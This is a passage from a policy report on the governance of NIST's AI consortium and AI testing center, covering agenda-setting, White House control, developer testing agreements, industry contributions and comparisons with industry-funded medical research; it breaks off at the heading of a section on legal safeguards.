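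An organization can also work with NIST without joining the consortium. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, is not on the October 2026 list, but NIST's March 2026 slides include it among the AI center's partners, alongside METR, RAND and others that share private tests or data under their own agreements.

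## Who sets the agenda of the AI consortium

Companies and industry associations make up most of the AI consortium, but they don't appear to have chosen its main subjects. Two presidents chose many of them, most of the rest came from NIST's staff, and one probably came from an intelligence agency. Members have more room to influence the details, such as what a draft standard counts as an adequate test. NIST publishes too little about the work of the consortium's groups for outsiders to tell how much companies have influenced those details.

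### The five working groups of 2024

The consortium's first five working groups came almost directly from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, a set of slides for NIST's outside advisers, described the groups as a means to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order. When the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, announced the consortium in February 2024, it named the same five subjects as priorities from the order.

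Biden had also given NIST a list of things to produce, with deadlines from June 2024 to January 2025. Each group's subject matches something on that list:

| Working group in 2024 | What the order required of NIST | The subject in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | A version of the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | No group, but NIST has published the document |
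| Synthetic content (text, images and sound that AI produces) | A report and guidance on authenticating content | No group |
| Capability evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for testing what AI can do | Kept, in groups on testing and evaluation |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Guidelines for red-teaming | No group of its own |
| Safety and security | A framework for writing secure software for generative AI | No group of that name, but NIST has revived one on chemical and biological security |

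NIST's staff also had their own plans. In the founding notice, NIST tied some of the research to a roadmap it had published with the Risk Management Framework, months before Biden's order. The notice gave the consortium nine tasks, three of which never got a working group: skills for AI workers, how people make sense of AI in different settings, and how the organizations that build and use a system depend on one another. None of the three is on Tabassi's list of deadlines.

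Members did have a say within the groups. An organization with enough people could join all five, and LF AI & Data, an open-source foundation, reported that members of its generative AI communities had done so. At the consortium's meeting in December 2024, NIST had members present their own work, including an assessment of how to prevent misuse of models that companies offer as an online service. But in its account of the meeting, NIST didn't say who had proposed these projects or whether it had turned others down.

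President Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025, and the consortium soon became mostly inactive. NIST's notice of May 2026 described the consortium's research as "ongoing", although the agency did not expect the work to resume in earnest until August. If members had set the agenda, they would have had less reason to stop when the president changed. But NIST was also losing staff at the time, which may explain part of the pause.

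### New wording in March 2025

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, called for AI systems free of "ideological bias". In early March NIST sent consortium members an updated agreement. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told members to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier agreement had encouraged them to work on detecting and correcting discrimination by AI models, for example on grounds of race, gender, age or economic inequality.

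NIST gives its current template only to qualifying applicants, so the public can't check the wording, but NIST's application page offers some indirect confirmation. The founding notice listed 17 fields in which members could offer expertise, including AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. By October 2026, NIST had removed those three from the page, along with trustworthy AI, red-teaming, the study of how people and AI work together, and "socio-technical methodologies", which examine a system together with the people and institutions around it. It had added one field, security vulnerabilities, and kept several less obvious ones, including psychometrics and economic analysis.

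NIST changed the agreement less than two months after the president's order, which suggests that the White House prompted the change. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. No published account shows a member company asking for the change.

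Removing a phrase from an agreement doesn't forbid the research. A university could still measure whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people with certain names, and call the work a test of accuracy. But the university would find it harder to persuade NIST or the other members to spend the consortium's time on the question, because fairness is no longer a stated objective.

### The six task groups of 2026

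In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which contains more than 90 recommendations. Over 25 of them name NIST, and one is to convene the AI consortium to establish a new science of measurement. FedScoop attributes the consortium's change of name and scope in May 2026 to that recommendation. In slides from March 2026, NIST had listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among the resources that would "advance Administration priorities".

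In 2023, the consortium's stated purpose was to promote the development and "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the 2026 notice, NIST shortened this to "the development and use of AI". By October 2026, the application page referred only to the development of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

NIST has not explained how it chose the six task groups, so some of the origins below are inferences from NIST's descriptions of the work and from its earlier programs.

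| Task group | What it does | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Testing "zero draft" | Drafts a standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | A NIST pilot project |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Builds tools for ARIA, NIST's program for assessing AI's risks and impacts | NIST staff, who announced ARIA in May 2024 |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identifies and ranks gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | The Action Plan in general terms, with members' input on the particulars |
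| BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) | Looks for remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services |
| Documentation cards | Writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | A NIST pilot project and "community input" |
| Chemical and biological security | Shares new methods for measuring and evaluating AI in these fields | The earlier consortium |

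None of the six groups clearly began with a request from members. The group on evaluation methods comes closest to letting members set the agenda, because its job is to decide which problems in the field matter most. If a developer persuades the group that measuring productivity is the most urgent need, over a safety organization's argument for measuring deception, that ranking could affect what NIST works on for years.

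The White House had more influence over the consortium's wider list of interests. According to PolicyRisk, the May notice lists 13 focus areas. At least five of them match specific items in the Action Plan: health care, energy, agriculture, forensic science and high-security data centers for AI. NIST also says on its application page that it selected the areas of application "based upon current domestic priorities".

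NIST still works on some subjects that have no task group. Authenticating digital content remains one of the 13 focus areas, and NIST tests tools for detecting deepfakes in separate programs. The AI center now handles most red-teaming and has built an automated system that searches for effective attacks on models. NIST had also finished its risk document for generative AI, so it may no longer have needed that working group.

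In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. Yet the BENGAL group is supposed to find "scalable solutions to misinformation", and it has "bias" in its name. The most likely explanation is that intelligence analysts need to know when a language model's output is misleading, even if the word "misinformation" is politically contentious. An agency with its own reasons for studying a subject was apparently able to keep it on the agenda, but a civil rights group has no comparable standing with NIST.

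### Zero drafts

A zero draft is a preliminary technical standard that NIST prepares with outside organizations and then hands to a private standards body. NIST wants these drafts to be "as thorough as possible" before it hands them over. They give members their best opportunity to influence a document that others may later have to follow. The process has four stages:

1. NIST publishes an outline and invites public comments. By March 2026 it had done this for two subjects, the testing of AI systems and the documentation of datasets and models.
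2. NIST turns the outline into a full draft and revises it with the help of outside organizations, including the consortium's task groups.
3. NIST works with those organizations to submit the draft to a standards body.
4. The standards body decides what to do with it, and may change it or adopt none of it.

Suppose the outline of a standard has a heading on retesting a chatbot after every major update. In the task group, several developers argue that this would be too expensive and belongs in a separate standard, and NIST agrees to remove it. The standards body then receives a long, competent draft that doesn't mention updates. Its committee could add the subject, but people given a nearly finished text tend to argue about the sentences already in it. The developers may also have their own engineers on that committee to defend the omission.

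All this could happen without anybody acting improperly, and the developers might be right about the cost. In this example, critics could compare the public outline with the full draft and ask NIST why the heading had disappeared. They would have no such evidence if members had persuaded NIST to leave the subject out before it published the outline.

Zero drafts could also reduce companies' influence. Taking part in a standards committee can require years of meetings, which a small charity or university department may lack the resources to attend. Sending NIST a comment on an outline takes far fewer resources. NIST says the pilot has two goals, to broaden participation and to produce AI standards faster.

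The idea of having members draft standards is older than the Trump administration's plan. Slides from a NIST workshop on the new AI Safety Institute already listed "draft standards" among the consortium's possible activities. In 2026, however, NIST presented the pilot as a response to an item in the Action Plan about using America's position in standards bodies to advocate approaches that "promote innovation". Some contributors, particularly foreign members, may be unhappy with a draft that NIST writes partly to advance a national policy.

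### The White House and the AI center's reports

The AI center tests particular models, so it can produce findings that would embarrass a developer if it published them. In June 2026 the White House restricted the center's freedom to publish such findings.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. The Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI (as the center was then called) to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. It linked the instruction to growing fears that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

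The new order, which Trump had signed on 2 June, told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, one of the two, would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The pause may therefore have resulted partly from a contest between agencies. CAISI was expected to continue its tests internally.

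Members of both parties in Congress objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He agreed that the government had to protect critical systems, but argued that published findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

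Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's assessments and for removing documents about its testing agreements with companies (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna was particularly concerned that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study these and publish the results "as appropriate", so it seemed to be withholding work it had ordered.

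The pause was not complete. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's page for CAISI also lists an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, published a week after the Journal's report. Both models compete with those of American developers, so the choice of what to assess was convenient for those companies. But the administration had its own reasons to warn people about Chinese models, and the pattern would probably have been the same even if no American company had asked for anything.

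ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, cites two former officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials did not want to be named, to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, which by then had become CAISSI.

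Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that politics might influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House might have findings altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

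The defenders are right that a small office the White House ignores won't have much effect on AI policy, however independent it is. But a committee of Congress can ask to see a signed and dated instruction from the Commerce Secretary, while there may be no record to request if a White House official suggests by phone that a report should wait. The former officials did not allege that anyone had changed a finding.

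### Does industry set the agenda?

Someone who thinks that the companies are really in charge of the consortium could argue as follows:

1. Most members are companies or represent companies.
2. Members decide what the consortium works on.
3. When members disagree about the details, companies usually win because they know more than anyone else.
4. The changes since 2025 are the ones companies wanted.
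5. Industry therefore sets the consortium's agenda.

The membership figure of about 60% is correct, but it does little to show who sets the agenda, because members don't vote on the program and NIST can overrule the steering committees. A bank and an AI developer may also want quite different things from a testing standard.

The government, rather than the members, has mostly set the consortium's main subjects. These came from Biden's order in 2024, and from the Action Plan, NIST's programs and IARPA in 2026. On the application page, NIST warns that activities may change with its own priorities, the government's priorities or advances in the technology, but it does not mention members' wishes. Members can still influence priorities through the group on evaluation methods, and NIST may have consulted some of them privately before it chose the six groups.

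It is much harder to check whether companies win arguments about details because they know more. The best numbers on what companies tell the government come from Tran and colleagues, who studied written comments on federal AI policy. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", and narrowed 208 results to 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. They kept only dockets that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

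These dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues discarded those shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to find every source a comment cited. When they tested the model on 101 documents they had marked up by hand, about 80% of the citations it extracted were correct. They then sorted the commenters into six types and compared how much evidence each type supplied, after adjusting for the length of the comments.

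Businesses cited less than every other type except individuals. For comments of equal length, the others compared with businesses as follows:

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade and coalition organizations | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

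Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade and coalition organizations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a possible division of labor, in which associations make the legal case for the firms they represent. Commenters of all types often cited their own work. Just 38 organizations accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

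These results suggest that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical literature in their public comments, but they are a poor guide to the consortium. A developer's engineer who tells a task group that a test would take three weeks and cost $2 million is using inside knowledge and doesn't need to cite anything. A competitor or critic can read and dispute the same claim in a public docket, but people outside a task group don't know that anyone made it.

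There are other reasons for caution. Tran and colleagues left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, although these could be one way to flood an agency with technical material. Their largest category of evidence is websites, which can be anything from a company blog to a serious technical report. They did not measure whether any comment changed a policy. They also go too far in treating civil society groups as "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of sources. A campaigning organization can cite 40 sources that all support its position.

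The consortium's own records would be better evidence, but there is no public list of its steering committee members, and NIST has not published the committees' minutes or a full list of what the working groups produced. The account of the December 2024 meeting is the main official description of the members' work. The six new task groups have had little time to finish anything. For now, outsiders cannot tell how often companies have persuaded a group to weaken or drop a test.

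It is also unproven that companies wanted the changes made since 2025, and some evidence suggests they did not. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI only a week before news of the publication pause, though a stronger center would not necessarily publish more. Biometric Update quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calling the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia". That is one scientist's opinion, and he seems to have been talking about universities, but it hardly suggests that the whole industry was demanding the new wording.

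Some companies may nevertheless have preferred a consortium that paid less attention to discrimination and safety, and they had other ways to seek one. Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. If companies persuaded the White House to write the Action Plan as it did, they influenced the consortium without having to win an argument inside it. Showing this would require evidence of what the companies asked for and how officials responded.

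## Staff, models and money contributed by industry

A company can influence NIST without winning arguments in a task group if the agency needs the company's help to do its work. An official who will need a company's engineer or model again next year has a reason not to upset that company now. The fees that members of the AI consortium pay are too small to create this kind of dependence. Contributed staff can create it on a particular project, and the AI center depends entirely on developers for access to their unreleased models.

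### Who pays the people

People from outside the government come to work at NIST on several different terms:

| | Who pays them | Whose ethics rules bind them |
|---|---|---|
| Guest researchers | Usually the organization that employs them | Their employer's, plus the conduct rules in their agreement with NIST |
| Contractors | Their employer, which NIST pays | Their employer's, plus the terms of the contract |
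| Staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Their university or nonprofit, which the government may reimburse | Most federal ethics laws, plus their home institution's rules |
| New employees from AI developers | NIST | All federal ethics laws |

Guest researchers from companies have the most obvious divided loyalty, because the company still decides their pay and promotion. They can also make NIST dependent on them without trying to. Suppose a cloud computing company sends an engineer for two years, and she writes software for testing AI agents that nobody else at NIST fully understands. If the company then complains that one of the tests is unfair, the project leader knows, without being told, that it could call her back next month.

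NIST could protect itself by having an employee learn the software, but it has fewer employees to spare than it did in 2024. The agency's published totals for associates don't list separately those paid by AI companies, so outsiders can't tell how common such arrangements are.

Contractors mostly want NIST to renew their contracts, so they have a reason to please the agency rather than the industry. Contractors who also work for AI developers, or hope to, have a reason to please those developers too.

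Employees who come from a developer draw a government salary and have to follow the strictest rules. They may still own shares in their old company, have friends there, or see AI as its staff do. NIST can hardly avoid hiring such people, since few others have worked on the largest models. Some officials also move from NIST to industry. Elizabeth Kelly directed the AI Safety Institute when it reached its testing agreement with Anthropic in 2024, and joined Anthropic the following year. According to the biographical note in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), Jake Taylor established CAISI and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI. Neither move is evidence that the official favored a future employer. But developers pay far more than the government, and a NIST scientist who hopes to work for one someday may prefer not to antagonize it.

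### Loans from universities and nonprofits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, certain nonprofits, and state, local and tribal governments. It does not cover companies, so OpenAI could not lend NIST an engineer this way. A think tank could, even if a donor with a stake in AI paid for much of its work.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a case of this kind at the White House, not at NIST. Benjamin Buchanan worked on AI policy for President Biden while Georgetown University continued to pay his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. He came from a Georgetown research center that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz,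 was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas complained in 2024 that staff on loan were shaping AI policy to benefit their organizations' funders. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

Because the government reimbursed the salary, the foundation was not paying for Buchanan's time in office. The link to Anthropic also runs through a donor, a foundation and a university, any of which could have had its own reasons for acting. The more plausible concern is that a foundation that spends $97 million on one school of thought increases the number of qualified people who belong to it, so an agency looking for help will find more of them.

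### The planned award to RAND

Open Philanthropy also featured in a dispute over NIST's plans. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that the agency planned to give two outside groups grants for AI safety research. A committee spokeswoman said there was no apparent competition or public notice. The aides became more worried when NIST did not mention the plans at a public meeting about the AI Safety Institute later that month or at a briefing for congressional staff in December.

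On 14 December, six members of the committee, from both parties, sent NIST a letter of complaint that did not name the two groups. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report on the letter, identifies one as RAND, a large research organization, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

The lawmakers objected to the lack of competition and to the quality of AI safety research. They said outside groups in the field often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to support their claims. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

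RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Senior RAND staff had also helped with the executive order that gave NIST its new tasks, so RAND might have earned money from work its own staff had recommended.

NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a repost of a later version of the story, adds that a RAND spokeswoman accused the committee of misrepresenting the organization.

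In this case NIST would have paid RAND, so it would not have depended on a gift. Any influence would have come from a foundation that had earlier paid for the expertise NIST wanted to use. The foundation was particularly concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and its grantees could have steered NIST toward measuring those risks and away from measuring discrimination or fraud. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, warned at the time about "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language".

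That would be agenda-setting, but not necessarily by industry. Some researchers in the news report suspected that the foundation's allies wanted to handicap competitors of the leading AI companies, or distract regulators from harms AI was already causing. But neither they nor the lawmakers showed that a company had asked for the award. Strict rules on catastrophic risk would also have been expensive for the leading developers.

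The dispute is better evidence of a flaw in NIST's procedure. If NIST had held an open competition, groups with a different view of what to measure could have applied, and NIST would have needed reasons to turn them down. Congress found out from NIST's staff and objected before NIST had announced any award.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He was gone within days. Accounts of what happened differ:

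- Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes Burns as reportedly pushed out after four days on the job.
- MeriTalk, summarizing the Washington Post, reports that he was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.
- Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites unnamed sources who said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. A department official thanked him and said it had decided to go in a different direction.

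Burns would have been in charge of testing models from two companies that had recently employed him, and he might have trusted their staff too easily, so someone worried about capture might have welcomed the decision to replace him. But a general concern about conflicts of interest doesn't fit the reports well, because it would have applied to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic. The department could also have kept him away from decisions about both companies for a while instead of replacing him.

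Burns more likely lost the job because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported that administration officials had attacked no other technology company in this way, and linked the conflict to Anthropic's refusal to flatter the White House. Congressman Khanna wrote in August that "many believe" hostility toward Anthropic was the reason.

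If so, the episode was political hostility toward one company, not capture by the industry. Other developers may have benefited from a weaker Anthropic, but none of the reports suggests that a competitor asked the White House to remove Burns. The episode also doesn't show that NIST was independent of Anthropic. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's newest model at the time, so the government was relying on the company's technology while officials attacked the company.

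Burns's removal could make the center more dependent on companies in the long run. Experts considering a job there now have to wonder whether the White House will object to a former employer, and most people with experience of the largest models have worked for one of a few companies. If these experts stay away, the center will need more help from those companies' current engineers.

The center has not had a settled leader since. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out, in a letter published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting director. The Commerce Department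 expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the post was still vacant.

Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes an October report by The Information, a technology news site. According to that report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross about six months earlier to manage the center with him. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A company that wanted to influence the center would therefore have good reason to lobby both men,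 and could do so without contributing anything to NIST.

### The testing agreements

The AI center has announced agreements with five American developers to test their models. The first two were with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

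Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. NIST had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

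The first two agreements are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), not CRADAs. NIST called them memoranda, and in 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the renegotiated versions "reflect updated MOUs". The three newer ones are most likely MOUs too, although NIST called them only "agreements". The AI center does sign CRADAs with other partners, and NIST used that term for the center's agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data without exposing it.

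The CRADA statute has standard rules about inventions and about how long NIST may keep joint results secret. It has none for a memorandum, so more depends on what the parties wrote. NIST did not include the text of any of the five agreements in its announcements. Nor did it explain how long before release a developer must provide a model, whether a developer can review or block a report on its own model, or who pays for the computing.

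According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the Commerce Department removed its page on the three new agreements without explanation and later redirected visitors to the center's general website. The article notes that the removal doesn't necessarily mean the testing had stopped.

The administration has been at least as secretive about a newer arrangement. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. According to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), filed in a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, the White House told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents, its legal basis or which companies had agreed to it. Officials reportedly acknowledged that it was not classified. Protect Democracy requested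 the records from four government offices and had received none by 1 September, when it sued.

Microsoft has described its agreement in more detail. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced that Microsoft and NIST would jointly develop "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for testing models. Microsoft's specialists in attacking AI systems probably know things that NIST's staff don't, and the work could lead to better tests. But Microsoft will help design tests for a market where it sells products. If a dataset leaves out the kinds of attack that Microsoft's models are most vulnerable to, NIST might not notice.

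### What a developer could withhold

The model itself is the most important thing a developer could withhold. The Next Web notes that a company could legally find a dangerous ability in its model, decline to submit the model for testing and release it anyway. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the administration has no authority to make such testing mandatory, and they propose a voluntary system using agencies' existing powers.

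A developer that takes part can also make the results less useful without openly refusing anything:

- **Safeguards.** To find out what a model can do, testers need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply one, which implies that they don't always.
- **Time.** A developer could hand over a model three days before release instead of three weeks, when there is no longer time to test it properly or fix what the testers find.
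- **Knowledge.** Suppose the testers find that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer's staff know that it completes half of them when it has better software tools, but nobody asks them. The center's report will be accurate about the tests it ran and misleading about the danger.
- **Computing.** A developer normally keeps an unreleased model on its own servers, so it can limit how much the testers use it. If a thorough evaluation took $100,000 worth of computing, 40 of them would cost $4 million, or a fifth of the center's budget for two years.

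A developer might do any of these things for innocent reasons, such as a rushed launch or a shortage of chips. The center's staff would often be unable to tell whether the reason was innocent. They might also hesitate to criticize a company publicly if they feared that the company would respond by providing its next model late.

This dependence may help explain which reports the center publishes. Several of its public assessments are of Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center can test those models without permission and has no relationship with the developers to protect. The terms of access alone could therefore lead it to publish more about Chinese models.

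But the developers also need the center. Microsoft says testing for threats to national security requires expertise that only bodies like CAISI and its British counterpart have. A company that withdrew would lose that help, and might have to explain to customers why its competitors were still taking part. Five developers have had agreements since May 2026, up from two, so a threat by any one of them to leave is less serious than before.

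The government has other ways to put pressure on a company. El-Mallawany describes how the Commerce Department used its export control powers on 12 June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers worldwide lost access within 90 minutes. The department withdrew its controls on 30 June. After that, a developer could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse a voluntary test. But the order doesn't make the center's tests more reliable, because a frightened company may hand over its model without volunteering what it knows about the model's weaknesses.

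### What the fee buys

At the consortium's fee of $1,000 a year, 280 members would pay $280,000, or 2.8% of the roughly $10 million a year that the Associated Press reported for the AI center. The 187 organizations on the October 2026 list would pay $187,000, or 1.9%.

The fee matters even less than these percentages suggest, because NIST may no longer charge it, and if NIST does, the center might not receive the money.

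NIST documents put the center's 2026 budget at $11 million. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts it at $15 million and calls that too little to test models systematically. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to give the center a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The fee is trivial compared with any of these figures, but the center has far less than its supporters think it needs, and companies can fill part of that gap with contributions other than money.

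NIST does not publish a value for those contributions to the AI consortium, but by a rough calculation they are probably worth far more than the fees. If each of the 187 members contributed one day a week from an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, their time would be worth about $7.5 million, 40 times the fees and three-quarters of the center's budget. Many members surely contribute less, but if only 20 of them gave that much, their time would still be worth more than four times the fees from all 187.

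The value of access to an unreleased model can't be calculated this way, because nobody sells such access. The consortium's fee is the least important contribution, though it is the easiest for outsiders to measure.

### Industry-sponsored drug studies

Researchers have studied the effects of industry support much more thoroughly in medicine than at NIST. The best-known summary is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They combined the results of 75 papers, most of which compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the result was more common in the industry's studies.

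| Result | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment appeared to work | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| The findings on harms were favorable | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The overall conclusion was favorable | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The conclusion agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The interval for harms is too wide to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

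Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-sponsored studies and others on most of the standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The extra favorable results probably came from decisions that those checks don't cover. For example, a company can compare its new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. A more innocent possibility is that companies mostly pay for large studies of drugs they already expect to work.

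The comparison between drug trials and NIST's work holds best for decisions made before anyone starts measuring. Testing a drug against a weak competitor is much like testing an AI model on an easy benchmark. Either choice can make the product look better than it is, even if the measurements are accurate. Such a choice could go unnoticed in joint work on test datasets, like Microsoft's with NIST.

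NIST's position is better in other respects. A drug company often designs the study, owns the data and helps to write the paper, whereas government staff run the AI center's evaluations. A drug study usually has one commercial sponsor, while the center works with five competing developers. If a test unfairly favored Google, OpenAI would have reason to complain. Competition gives much less protection when all five want the same thing, such as a test they will all pass.

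The Cochrane figures show that checking how carefully a study was carried out is not enough to detect a sponsor's influence. They come from a different kind of research and sponsorship, so they don't establish that NIST's findings are 27% too favorable to companies.

### The alcohol trial

In the second case, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, sought industry money for a trial to test whether one alcoholic drink a day protects against heart disease. The trial was to enroll about 7,800 people and cost roughly $100 million. Five alcohol companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev and Heineken, pledged about $68 million of this through a foundation that raises private money for NIH.

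NIH investigated after the New York Times reported in March 2018 on how the trial had obtained its funding. It found that staff at its alcohol research institute had been meeting the companies since 2013 to win their support, although NIH policy forbade employees to solicit such gifts. The staff had hidden some of these contacts from colleagues. Outside scientists who hoped to run the trial had joined the talks and presented the trial to the companies as a chance to show that moderate drinking was healthy.

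The design suited that aim, because the trial was large and long enough to detect a benefit to the heart but probably not an increase in cancer. NIH's director, Francis Collins, stopped it in June 2018, when only 105 people had enrolled.

The officials wanted to do an expensive study that Congress had not given them enough money for, so they made it attractive to the people who could pay. No company had to bribe or threaten anyone. An AI center with $10 million and a long list of models to test could be tempted in the same way. Its staff might drop an embarrassing test from a proposal before showing it to a developer, because they assumed the developer would refuse. The public would lose the test, but this might not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, since the developer would have done nothing.

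The cases differ most in their funding. Alcohol companies had promised about two-thirds of the cost of the trial, and they all sold the product under study. Consortium fees would cover less than 3% of the AI center's budget, and they come from banks, universities and civil rights groups as well as developers. The comparison is less reassuring for unreleased models, because developers supply all of them.

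NIST also has less to hide than NIH did when it asks companies for help, because it advertises openly for consortium members and the law allows it to accept what they contribute. At NIH, investigators could point to a rule that officials had broken and to emails in which they had tried to hide the violation. If a developer's contribution influenced a NIST test in the same way, everyone involved might have followed the rules, and an investigator would have to work out what the test would have looked like without the contribution.

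## Safeguards now in force

Several federal laws and NIST policies limit how companies can influence the agency. But Congress wrote most of the laws for other purposes, such as preventing officials from profiting from their own decisions and regulating committees that formally advise the government. The safeguards work best against a NIST employee who owns shares in a company, and worst against companies that influence which questions NIST studies.

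### The criminal conflict-of-interest statute

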